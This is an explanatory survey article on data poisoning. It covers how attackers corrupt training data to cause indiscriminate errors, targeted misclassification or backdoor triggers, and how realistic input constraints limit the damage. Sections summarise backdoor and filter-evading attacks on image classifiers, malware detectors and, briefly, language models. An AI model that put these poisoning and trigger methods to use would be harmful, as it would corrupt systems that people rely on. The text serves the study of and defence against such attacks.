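# Data poisoning under natural input constraints, compared with unconstrained poisoning

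## How poisoned training data changes a model

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters samples in a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. The first known case dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, according to the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Developers of deep learning models now draw on web scraping, open datasets and outside vendors, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that nobody can practically inspect every sample in collections of that size. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, count Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the cases of poisoning outside the laboratory.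 Tay learned from its conversations with users and picked up offensive statements from them.

### Training, and what poison does to it

A training set is a list of samples. In the simplest setting each sample pairs an input $x$, say a photograph or an email, with a label $y$, say "stop sign" or "spam". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ is large when the model's output for $x$ is far from $y$ and small when it is close. Training means looking for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the data $D$:

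$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

For simple models, a computer can find this minimum almost exactly. For neural networks, developers settle for gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of samples.

Each training sample contributes one term to the total loss. Poison adds or alters terms, which can change which parameters give the lowest total. A simple example is a model with one parameter that predicts the same number for every input. If the loss is the squared error, the best parameter is the average of the labels. If 99 clean samples have the label 0, one poisoned sample with the label 50 moves the average, and so the model's prediction, to 0.5. If the attacker can't use labels above 1, one poisoned sample moves the prediction only to 0.01, and reaching 0.5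 takes 99 of them. Real models are far more complicated, but with them too, an attacker limited to less extreme samples needs more of them.

The poison count is the number of poisoned samples in a training set. The poison share is the fraction of the set that is poisoned, measured in samples or, for text, sometimes in tokens (the word fragments that language models read). In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) added up to 60 poisoned images to 1,000 clean pictures of handwritten digits. With 60 poisoned images, the share was 60/1,060, or 5.7%, and the error of a simple classifier nearly doubled. For a training set of fixed size, either measure can be calculated from the other, but as the set grows, the same count becomes a smaller share. This difference began to matter in practice when about 250 documents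 proved enough to plant a backdoor in language models of quite different sizes.

### The attacker's problem has two levels

The attacker chooses the poison first. The victim, meaning whoever trains the model, then trains on the mixture. Write $D$ for the clean data, $P$ for the poison, $k$ for the largest poison count the attacker can manage and $A$ for a score that is high when the attacker gets what they want. $F$ is the feasible set: all the pairs of input and label from which the attacker may choose. The attack is then

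$$\max_{P\subseteq F,\;|P|\le k}\;A(\hat\theta)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|D\cup P|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Mathematicians call this a bilevel optimisation problem because one optimisation is nested inside another. Cinà and colleagues use the same scheme, in slightly different notation, for all the main kinds of poisoning.

Optimising poisoned data is hard because the poison affects the attacker's score only through the trained parameters. Even to learn how good one candidate is, the attacker has to train a model on it. Improving a candidate is harder, because the attacker needs to know how the finished model would change if one poisoned input changed slightly. For simple models, the attacker can calculate this from the fact that the slope of the training loss is zero at the end of training and must stay zero when the poison changes.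 But the calculation inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, and, as Muñoz-González and colleagues note, the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Their method stops training early and traces its steps backwards to get the slope of the attacker's score, which made it possible to optimise poison directly against a small neural network.

Even for small models, researchers usually still cannot find the best attack and prove that it is the best. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) ran exact solvers on eight datasets with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use. None of their 128 one-hour runs produced a proof that an attack was optimal. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues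 (2026) obtained such proofs for an attacker who only flips labels in a training set of 100 points, but only for up to five flipped labels.

A harmful attack is much easier to find than the best one. On seven of their eight datasets, Costa and colleagues needed less than a second, on average, to compute poison with an ordinary local search, which improves a starting guess until no small step helps. On the eighth, a collection of emails for spam filtering, the search took about a minute with poison equal to 5% of the clean training data, and the result cut accuracy on new emails by 26 percentage points. The same proportion of poison lowered a biopsy classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 points. Results like these can be enough for an attacker, but they aren't enough to measure how much a constraint limits the damage, because a successful attack shows only that at least this much damage is possible.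 If an attack under some constraint does badly, the constraint may be the reason, or the search may have missed a better attack.

### Three goals

The score $A$ expresses what the attacker is after, and the literature distinguishes three main goals.

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants the model to err on test inputs in general, so $A$ is the loss on clean data not used in training. NIST calls this an availability attack because the model becomes useless to everybody. NIST observes that routine accuracy measurements usually expose the attack.

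A targeted attack changes the model's output for one or a few chosen test inputs, with little effect on overall accuracy. The attacker picks a target $x_t$ and a wrong class $y_p$, and looks for poison that minimizes the poisoned model's loss on $(x_t,y_p)$. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attempts in which the poisoned model assigns the target to the chosen wrong class. Averaging this rate can hide large differences between targets and between wrong classes. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 photographs of aeroplanes from a standard image collection, aiming each at all nine wrong classes, with a poison share of 1% and eight trials per combination. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack worked every time in 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17%.

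In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or a particular phrase. The attacker adds the trigger to the poisoned samples, typically with a label of their choice, and the model learns to associate the two. Here $A$ rewards the wrong output on inputs with the trigger and the right output on inputs without it.

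Some attacks fall between affecting a few chosen inputs and affecting all of them. Muñoz-González and colleagues also ran an attack of this kind, meant to make a classifier read handwritten eights as threes. With less than 4% of the training data poisoned, the error on eights rose from about 20% to 50%.

Data poisoning changes a model's training data, whereas an adversarial example is a test input altered to fool a model that has already been trained. Indiscriminate and targeted poisoning attacks leave the test input unchanged. A backdoor attack requires both poisoned training data and a test input that contains the trigger.

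### What the attacker can touch and what the attacker knows

Some attackers add poisoned samples to the clean data, while others replace clean samples with poisoned ones. Adding 50 poisoned samples to 1,000 clean ones makes the poisoned share of the training set 50/1,050, or 4.8%. Replacing 50 of the clean samples instead makes the share 5% and leaves 50 fewer clean samples to counteract the poisoned ones. Xu and colleagues call replacement notably easier for this reason, and concede that a real attacker would have no control over the clean data. Work on targeted attacks nevertheless usually assumes replacement. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) limits the attacker by the number of items that differ between the clean and poisoned sets, so replacing one sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

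What an attacker knows matters as much as what they can access. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of these, and NIST places a range of "gray-box" cases in between. In most black-box poisoning, the attacker trains a surrogate model, designs poison against it, and hopes that the poison also works on the victim's model. Researchers often study white-box attackers even where nobody expects them in practice, because a defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge should also work against one who knows less.

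### The feasible set and the meanings of "natural"

In unconstrained poisoning, the attacker may pair any input in the model's input space with any label. That space is still bounded, since a pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness. Poisoning becomes constrained when at least one requirement of realism shrinks the feasible set further. Authors define the boundary between the two differently. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, a 2023 paper, lets the attacker set every feature and the label, but only within a "feasible domain of valid data points".

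If one feasible set lies inside another, and everything else stays the same, the best attack from the smaller set cannot beat the best attack from the larger one. Costa and colleagues rely on this when they let their attacker use fractions, even though some of the data consist of whole-number scores from 1 to 10. They accept that the resulting poison may be physically impossible, but point out that the optimum over this larger set is an upper limit on what any realizable attack could achieve.

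"Natural input constraints" is not a standard technical term. Muñoz-González and colleagues use the more general term "data manipulation constraints", and NIST uses the narrower "label limit". People use words like "natural" and "realistic" for at least five separate requirements without distinguishing them.

- A valid input could exist in its domain. Word counts are whole numbers, and a piece of malware still has to run and do its work after the attacker has edited it.
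- A statistically ordinary input lies where clean data lie. This is a matter of comparison with other samples, so an input can be perfectly valid and still stand out.
- A correct label is the one a careful human would give. Poisoning under this requirement is called clean-label poisoning.
- A small change keeps the poisoned input close to the real input it was made from. The usual perturbation bound is $\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$: no single feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, may move by more than $\varepsilon$.
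- Text that reads normally and survives a data pipeline looks like something a person would write, and also gets through the collection, filtering and removal of duplicates that come before training.

The second requirement reduces the damage each poisoned sample does. The most damaging samples tend to look least like clean data, as *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) explains, so an attacker who has to avoid detection needs more samples. NIST's version of the third requirement is about who controls the label. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis service, where antivirus software labels it. If the software gives the file a false label, the sample still meets NIST's condition because the attacker didn't choose the label, but it fails the careful human's condition.

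An attacker can also label an unedited photograph of a dog "cat". The photograph is a valid input, at zero distance from a real picture. It is ordinary among photographs in general, though it may stand out among pictures of cats. Only the label is wrong, so the input is natural but the sample, which is the input paired with its label, is not. Cinà and colleagues report a real attack of this kind, in which extremists submitted images of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to poison Google's image search. The false label can also be a number. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker starts from real data points and may shift their labels within a total budget.

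An attacker can keep the correct label on a photograph of a dog but alter its pixels, too slightly for anyone to notice, so that the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a very different target. This technique is called feature collision. The label is correct and the change is small, but no camera would have produced that pattern of pixels by itself. A medical record with a score of 3.7 on a whole-number scale could not occur naturally either, even though it is close to a real record, can have the right diagnosis, and might well pass a test for outliers.

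## Poisoning with no limits on the inserted points

Take 1,000 clean values that lie between −3 and 3 and average 0, and suppose an attacker adds ten more. If each of the ten is 1,000, the new mean is

$$\frac{1000\cdot 0+10\cdot 1000}{1010}\approx 9.9,$$

far outside the range of the clean data. If the attacker has to stay within the valid range, the best choice is ten values of 3, and the mean moves only to 30/1010, or about 0.03. The poison share is about 1% in both cases, but the damage differs by a factor of more than 300.

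Adding more poisoned values makes up for only part of this difference. With 500 valid values, the attacker can move the mean to 1, but no number of valid values can move it to 9.9, because the mean of numbers no larger than 3 cannot exceed 3.

Statisticians call the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far its breakdown point. For the mean it is zero. The median is much more robust, since ten extra values, however large, shift it past only a few neighbouring clean values. Linear regression with squared error behaves like the mean. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) points out that one poisoned sample can make the regression's parameters arbitrarily large, and shows that an attacker with no limits on the samples can produce any chosen parameters with a vanishingly small share of poison. Classifiers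 are often harder to manipulate.

### Moving a point, flipping a label, adding a trigger

A support vector machine is a classifier trained to separate two classes with a wide margin on either side of the boundary. Its hinge loss is zero for training points on the correct side and beyond the margin, and grows steadily the further a point lies on the wrong side. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out where to put a single harmful point. Their attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and has a separate validation set. The attacker copies a training point from one class, gives it the label of the other, and moves it a small step in the direction that most increases the hinge loss on the validation set. After each step the attacker updates the classifier and calculates a new direction, stopping when the gain becomes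 negligible.

Biggio and his co-authors tried this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0) with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started from an ordinary image with a flipped label, and the finished attack did considerably more damage than that random label flip alone. The attack also made the image look more like the digit in its false label. For example, the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" became straighter. With so few training images, the results varied a lot from run to run, and a single image was 1% of the training set.

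As in the mean example, the validation loss for a linear support vector machine has no maximum, because it keeps growing as the poisoned point moves outwards. Biggio and colleagues therefore stopped the search when the point moved too far from the training data. In a two-dimensional demonstration, they confined the point to a square, and it ended up in a corner. So even this attack, which made no attempt at realism, needed some limit on the inserted point for a best attack to exist.

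Label flipping is simpler. The attacker changes only some of the labels, so the feasible set contains only real inputs, each with any label. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert for choosing flips to maximize a support vector machine's error. Flipped labels are also useful in designing model-targeted attacks, in which the attacker first chooses a harmful set of parameters and then looks for poison that makes the victim's training end near them. An easy way to get such a target is to train on data with many flipped labels. The attacker can then try to reach it with fewer, better-placed samples.

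A backdoor attack with wrong labels also adds a trigger to the input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, copied randomly chosen images of handwritten digits, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark, and gave the copies a false label. Because the clean data pair the same shapes with the correct labels, only the bright pixel distinguishes the two cases, so the network learns to rely on it. Across all 90 combinations of true digit and false label, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the images with the trigger. The attack still worked when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set.

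Gu and colleagues then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. A stop sign with a note on it is a valid input, so only the poisoned sample's label is unrealistic. But the attacker in these experiments carried out the whole training, and for some of the digit attacks adjusted the training settings to make it converge. An attacker with access only to the data couldn't adjust those settings.

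### The error that arbitrary samples can force

Learning theorists had been studying unconstrained poisoning since the 1980s. Leslie Valiant proposed the malicious noise model in 1985, and Kearns and Li developed it further in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In this model, a learning algorithm draws training samples one at a time. Each sample comes from the clean distribution with a correct label with probability $1-\eta$, and an adversary chooses both the input and the label with probability $\eta$. The noise rate $\eta$ is therefore the expected share of poisoned samples. The adversary knows the correct classifier, the distribution and the algorithm's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

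Kearns and Li proved that for essentially every learning problem, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of $r$ once the noise rate reaches $r/(1+r)$. Equivalently, a noise rate of $\eta$ can force an error rate of $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is 1.01% for 1% noise and 11.1% for 10% noise. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* stresses that this limit holds however many samples the algorithm collects.

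The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two candidate classifiers that disagree about whether a single email is spam. This email makes up a fraction $r$ of the clean distribution. Clean copies arrive with the true label at the rate $(1-\eta)r$, and the adversary uses all the noise to add copies with the opposite label at the rate $\eta$. The two rates are equal exactly when $\eta=r/(1+r)$. Half the copies are then labeled spam whichever classifier is correct, so no amount of data can show which one is. An algorithm that picks one label will therefore be wrong on a fraction $r$ of clean inputs in one of the two cases.

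An algorithm that instead labels this email by a coin toss is wrong on it only half the time. Blanc (2026) showed in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomized predictions halve the error in general. The best achievable error under malicious noise is $\tfrac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$, half of what a deterministic classifier can guarantee.

Every poisoned sample in this argument is an email that also occurs in the clean data, and only its label is false. The limit would therefore still hold if all inputs had to be valid, but requiring correct labels would rule out this attack.

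An adversary who can also choose which clean samples to overwrite does more harm. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this setting, called *nasty noise*, in which the adversary sees the whole clean training set before picking the samples to corrupt. The lowest error that a deterministic classifier can guarantee is now $2\eta$, because each corrupted sample can remove a true label and add a false one. This is the theoretical counterpart of the advantage that attackers gain from replacing samples instead of adding them.

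These limits are also roughly achievable. Blanc and colleagues note that, given unlimited computing time, an algorithm can keep its error to a small multiple of $\eta$ under either kind of noise by choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training samples. For such an algorithm, each poisoned sample counts as one disagreement, so a value of 1,000 gives an attacker no advantage over a well-chosen ordinary value. But this search usually takes far too long, so practical algorithms minimize a loss that is easier to handle.

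### How much poison a chosen set of parameters requires

For those practical algorithms, Lu and colleagues asked how much poison it takes to make training end at particular parameters $w$. Training has settled when the gradient, the slope of the average loss, is zero. Let $\mu$ stand for the clean data and $\nu$ for the poison, and let $g(\mu)$ and $g(\nu)$ be the gradients at $w$, averaged over each. Let $\varepsilon_d$ be the poison count divided by the number of clean samples, so that ten poisoned samples added to 1,000 clean ones give $\varepsilon_d=0.01$. The parameters are *poisoning reachable* if some permitted poison satisfies

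$$g(\mu)+\varepsilon_d\,g(\nu)=0.$$

The gradients of the poisoned samples must cancel the gradient of the clean data, so if the attacker has half as many poisoned samples, each must contribute twice as much on average. With squared error this is always possible, because an extreme sample can have an arbitrarily large gradient.

Logistic regression is different. Write the label $y$ as +1 or −1, and let $t=y\,w^{\top}x$ be a sample's score, which is positive if the target parameters classify the sample correctly. The part of the sample's gradient that points along $w$ is $-t/(1+e^{t})$. This can be as large as the attacker likes, but it never falls below about −0.28. It follows that the attacker can reach $w$ only if

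$$\varepsilon_d\;\ge\;\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w,\,g(\mu)\rangle}{W(1/e)},\;0\right\}.$$

Here $\langle w,g(\mu)\rangle$ is the inner product of the target parameters with the clean gradient. When it is positive, the clean data pull the parameters back towards zero. $W$ is Lambert's function, and $W(1/e)$ is the number $u$ for which $ue^{u}=1/e$, about 0.28. If the inner product is 0.1, $\tau$ is about 0.36, so the attacker needs at least 36 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, or 26% of the combined data.

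This minimum applies even though the inputs are unrestricted. A poisoned sample counters the clean data most strongly at a score of about 1.28, where the target model classifies it correctly by a moderate margin, and its effect weakens at higher scores. Extreme points become useful when the inner product is negative. The poison must then contribute a positive slope, and distant, badly misclassified points can make that slope arbitrarily large, so any poison share above zero is enough.

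On a small two-dimensional problem, the formula predicted the outcome closely. The attack by Lu and colleagues reduced a logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to zero once $\varepsilon_d$ reached the threshold. For neural networks, reaching the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues calculated a threshold of 1.29, which means more poison than clean data, for producing a version of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with accuracy about 22 percentage points lower on the CIFAR-10 photographs. That threshold is for reaching one exact set of parameters, though, and an attacker may settle for less. With $\varepsilon_d$ at 3%, the same attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 5.5 for an earlier method.

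### Why some datasets are hard to poison

The threshold depends on which parameters the attacker wants. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues derived a limit on the damage from any indiscriminate attack on a linear classifier. In the notation used here, with $F$ for the feasible set, it is

$$\text{error after poisoning}\;\le\;L(h_c)+\varepsilon_d\,\ell_M\big(\mathrm{Size}(F)\big).$$

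The classifier $h_c$, with weights $w_c$, is trained on clean data, and $L(h_c)$ is its average loss on clean data. $\mathrm{Size}(F)$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of $w_c^{\top}x$ among permitted inputs. The function $\ell_M$ gives the loss of a point at a given distance on the wrong side of the boundary; for the hinge loss, this is one plus the distance.

Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the mixture of clean data and poison, so the poisoned classifier's total loss cannot exceed that of $h_c$ on the same mixture. The loss of $h_c$ is $L(h_c)$ on the clean data and at most $\ell_M(\mathrm{Size}(F))$ on any permitted poisoned sample. Since every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, the error rate can't be larger than the loss. $L(h_c)$ is small when the classes are far apart and have little spread, and a small feasible set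 limits $\ell_M(\mathrm{Size}(F))$.

The limit is loose. For telling 1s from 7s with 3% poison, a refined version of the limit allows an error of up to 20.1%, while the best known attacks reached 3.6%. But the two quantities the limit depends on track the actual damage well. The table gives results for linear support vector machines with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. "Separation" is the distance between the class averages, measured along $w_c$.

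| Task | Clean error (%) | Added error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size of $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Income from census data (Adult) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Spam in the Enron emails | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

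Datasets differ in many ways besides their feasible sets, so Suya and colleagues ran a second experiment with the 1s and 7s to isolate the feasible set's effect. They kept the clean data and the number of poisoned points fixed and changed only the permitted range of the poisoned pixels. With the normal range of 0 to 1, the attack added 2.4 percentage points of error. With a range of 0 to 5 it added 7.8 points, and with 0 to 10 it added 15.6. No real image has pixel values above 1 on this scale, so the wider ranges are hypothetical, but the experiment shows directly how much a basic validity requirement limits this attack.

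When the attacker wants errors on only one group, some groups in a dataset are harder to attack than others. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an online article about attacks on linear support vector machines, compares two groups from the census data, both of which the clean model classified perfectly. The attack needed 281 poisoned samples to make the model misclassify at least half of the divorced craft and repair workers, and 1,490 to do the same for people who had never married. In the article's two-dimensional examples, groups in the middle of a cluster were the hardest to attack, because moving the decision boundary past them also misclassified many of their neighbours.

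### Why a constraint cannot make the best attack stronger

Let $F$ be the feasible set without realism requirements, and let $F'$ be the set that remains after adding one such requirement. The argument that it can only weaken the attacker has four premises.

1. Every sample in $F'$ is also in $F$.
2. Both attackers may add up to $k$ samples and want to maximize the same score $A$.
3. The victim trains on the clean data and on every sample the attacker submits, using the same procedure in both cases.
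4. The comparison is between the best possible attack from each set.

By the first two premises, any collection of poison open to the constrained attacker is open to the unconstrained one as well. By the third, the same collection leads to the same trained model, and so to the same score. The unconstrained attacker can therefore always copy the constrained attacker's best attack, and may have something better:

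$$\max_{P\subseteq F',\,|P|\le k}A(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\max_{P\subseteq F,\,|P|\le k}A(\hat\theta).$$

For any type of model, the threshold $\tau$ remains a minimum under any further restriction on the poison, and a certificate that covers arbitrary replacement of samples also covers natural-looking replacements.

A constraint doesn't reduce the damage an attacker can do if the best unconstrained poison already satisfies it. In the malicious noise example, for instance, a validity requirement would make no difference. In other cases the reduction is large. When Lu and colleagues clipped their poisoned digits to the value range of the clean images, the damage to logistic regression with 3% poison fell from 22.8 percentage points to 11.3.

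Published attacks often don't satisfy the fourth premise. On the Enron emails, Suya and colleagues found that several attacks did less damage with more poison, which an optimal attack on the linear models they tested would never do. A constrained attack could therefore do more damage than a poorly optimized unconstrained one without contradicting the argument.

If the victim filters the data, the third premise fails, because the model no longer trains on all the samples the attacker submits. Suppose the victim in the mean example discards everything outside the range from −3 to 3. Ten values of 1,000 now have no effect, while ten values of 3 still move the mean by 0.03, so the more extreme attack is now weaker. An unconstrained attacker who knows about the filter can still submit ten 3s and move the mean by the same amount. The inequality between the best attacks therefore still holds if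 both attackers face the same filter and plan for it, but the filter changes the ranking of particular attacks, and attacks designed to evade filters rely on that change.

A filter may narrow the gap in damage between unclipped and clipped poison, but unclipped poison can still do more harm. Lu and colleagues tested their attack on logistic regression against Sever, a defence that removes the training samples with the most unusual gradients. Sever cut the damage from the unclipped poison from 22.8 points to 12.8, but that from the clipped poison only from 11.3 to 9.7. Suya and colleagues directly observed that attacks do less damage when filters shrink the set of permitted points. For the Enron emails, filters that remove outlying points made this set much smaller, yet the attack still added 25.6 percentage points of error, compared with 31.9 without the filters. On the 1s and 7s, with 10%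 poison, the same kind of filtering cut the added error from 7.7 points to 1.0, but it also doubled the error without any poison, from 1.2% to 2.4%.

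## Inputs that could really occur

A poisoned input is valid if it can exist in the domain and the attacker can produce it. The input here is the object the victim collects before turning it into numbers, such as an email, a program, a photograph or a database entry. Its validity doesn't depend on its label, how common it is, or how closely it resembles a real sample. For example, an email that lists every word in the dictionary is valid because anyone can send one, although hardly anyone does.

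Whether the attacker can produce the object matters as much as whether it could exist. A software flaw with an unusual severity score could well exist, but an attacker who can't get it into the public vulnerability databases can't use it as poison.

### From features back to objects

Many classifiers never read the object itself. A separate program first extracts features from it, such as the words in an email or the permissions an app requests. Write $\varphi$ for this step, so that an object $z$ becomes the feature vector $\varphi(z)$, and let $Z_a$ be the set of objects the attacker can produce. If validity is the only requirement, the feasible set is

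$$F_{\text{valid}}=\{(\varphi(z),y)\;:\;z\in Z_a,\ y\text{ any label}\}.$$

Poison is easiest to optimize as a feature vector, because the attacker can adjust each number slightly by following the gradient. But the search can end at a vector that isn't $\varphi(z)$ for any working program or real document. Muñoz-González and colleagues optimized poison this way against a spam filter with 54 features, each recording whether a certain word is present, and against a ransomware detector with 400 features for a program's actions and its changes to the system. With 15% of the training data poisoned, the error of two simple spam classifiers rose to as much as 30%. The researchers built no emails or programs from the poisoned feature vectors. Writing an email with a chosen set of words is easy, but it is much harder to write a program that shows a chosen combination of 400 behaviours and still runs.

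Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave a formal account of this gap. They wrote it for attacks on already trained models, but an attacker who edits programs for a training set faces the same difficulty. Suppose the attacker wants to change an object's features from $x$ to $x+\delta$. For software, there is usually no way to calculate the required object from the features, so the attacker edits the program and extracts its features again. The result is

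$$\varphi(z')=x+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side-effect features, which change only because the edited object has to work. For example, adding a call to a system function also requires valid arguments and imported libraries, and these can switch on features of their own. The side effects follow no particular direction, so they may help the attack or weaken it.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack with real objects can succeed only if some attack on the features succeeds. The reverse also holds if the attacker can make every permitted feature change without side effects, as when they can set each pixel of an image individually. The paper also lists four requirements for a realistic object, of which validity covers only the first two: the attacker has the means to make the edits, the object keeps its function, it looks plausible to a human inspector, and the edits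 survive automatic preprocessing.

One way to meet natural input constraints is to transplant working code. Pierazzi and colleagues took pieces of code from harmless Android apps, along with everything the pieces needed to run, and inserted them into malware. They only added code, to avoid disturbing the malware's own functions, and the process took a few minutes per app on average.

### What an attacker knows and can change

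Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, described attackers along four dimensions, whose initials form the name FAIL:

- Features: which features the attacker knows about.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the training algorithm.
- Instances: which of the victim's training samples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

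Validity enters this framework mainly through leverage. The other three dimensions concern knowledge, which determines how well the attacker's surrogate model matches the victim's.

Suciu and colleagues then built StingRay, a targeted attack, to meet four realistic conditions. The poisoned samples must have correct labels, because someone other than the attacker assigns them. Each sample must resemble existing training data. Together, the samples must do little damage to the model's overall performance, and they must still work when the attacker designs them with incomplete knowledge of the victim.

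To make a malicious app pass as harmless, for instance, StingRay starts with a harmless app similar to the target and gives it some of the target's features. It discards any modified app that noticeably harms the surrogate model's performance. StingRay repeats this with further apps until the surrogate misclassifies the target or the attacker reaches a maximum poison count. The table shows the results for four classification tasks when the attacker had full knowledge.

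| Application | What the attacker alters | Maximum poison count | Average poison count | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | Pixels | 64 | 16 | 70 |
| Detecting Android malware | App permissions, system calls, web addresses | 425 | 77 | 50 |
| Predicting which software flaws criminals will exploit | Tweets about known flaws | 20 | 7 | 6 |
| Predicting data breaches | Blacklist records of organizations | 50 | 18 | 34 |

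The count for photographs looks low partly because the victim was updating an already trained network on small batches that contained the poison. Training from scratch on the full dataset would dilute 16 images much more.

The attack on the exploit predictor mostly failed because the attacker had so little control over the training data. New training samples came from vulnerability databases, so the attacker could only tweet about flaws already listed there. The tweets changed the word counts and traffic statistics but not the severity score or the product affected. If the data contained few flaws similar to the target, the attacker reached the limit on poisoned samples before the prediction changed.

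Suciu and colleagues also measured the effect of leverage. The success rate for data breaches combines a rate of 63% when the attacker could influence more of the blacklist features with a rate of 5% when the attacker could influence fewer. For Android malware, restricting the attacker to the app's manifest, a file that declares its permissions and components, left about 40% of the features open to change and lowered the success rate from 50% to 32%. The rate fell even more, to 12%, when the attacker could change every feature but knew only 60% of them.

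Limiting how much of a photograph the attacker could alter did not make StingRay less successful. The attack succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker could alter a quarter of the image, 78% with three quarters, and 70% with the whole image. A restriction cannot improve the best possible attack, so StingRay's search must have missed better poison when it could alter the whole image. Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller changes made the poisoned images less conspicuous as a group.

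They also tried to build the Android poison. Of 25,482 planned apps, 5,850 (23%) did not produce valid files because the feature names didn't match the entries in the manifest. Most of the remaining apps kept the harmless label they needed. Among those made from apps that antivirus software still considered harmless, 89% passed the same check after the changes.

### Malware with a trigger that still runs

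Security companies train malware detectors on files that anyone can submit to online scanning services. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who submits harmless programs with a trigger, a particular combination of feature values, and later adds the same trigger to malware. The attacker chooses the trigger by estimating how strongly each feature influences the detector's decisions.

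The main dataset has 600,000 labelled training samples of Windows programs, each described by 2,351 features. In the first experiments, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless programs. With a poison share of 1%, or 6,000 programs, and a trigger of eight features, a detector based on decision trees caught less than 3% of the malware with the trigger, while the same detector trained on clean data caught all of it. With a trigger of 16 features, the poisoned detector caught 0.02%.

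Severi and colleagues then wrote a tool that edits real programs, which ruled out most of the features because they are hashes. For example, a hash function sorts the text found in a file into a fixed number of counters, and it is extremely difficult to edit the file so that these counters take chosen values. Only 35 features remained, and some of these depend on each other. Adding a writable section to a program, for instance, also increases its total number of sections. Removing such conflicts left the attacker with 17 features.

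Severi and colleagues describe the resulting loss of effectiveness as slight, and report that doubling the share of poisoned data to 2% made up for it against the decision-tree detector. The loss looks larger in some of their figures. With 17 features and 1% poisoned data, an attacker who could query the detector but not look inside it reduced its detection rate on malware with the trigger to 44.6%. They report that this attacker was only slightly weaker than one with full access.

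The tool also failed on some files in a test of 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. It successfully added the trigger designed for the decision-tree detector to 75 of the harmless programs, all of which remained harmless in a test environment. Of the malicious programs, 93 behaved maliciously before editing, but only 47 could take the trigger and still do so. In more than 90% of the cases where the tool couldn't add the trigger, the file was already larger than the size the trigger required. An attacker with thousands of programs to choose from can skip the unsuitable ones.

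Similar attacks worked on other file types. For PDF documents, the attacker could edit 30 of 135 features, and 1.5% poison reduced detection of malicious files with the trigger to 21% on average. For Android apps, the attacker only added permissions and hardware requirements to the manifest, and 2% poison reduced detection to 43%.

### Sunglasses, stickers and cars

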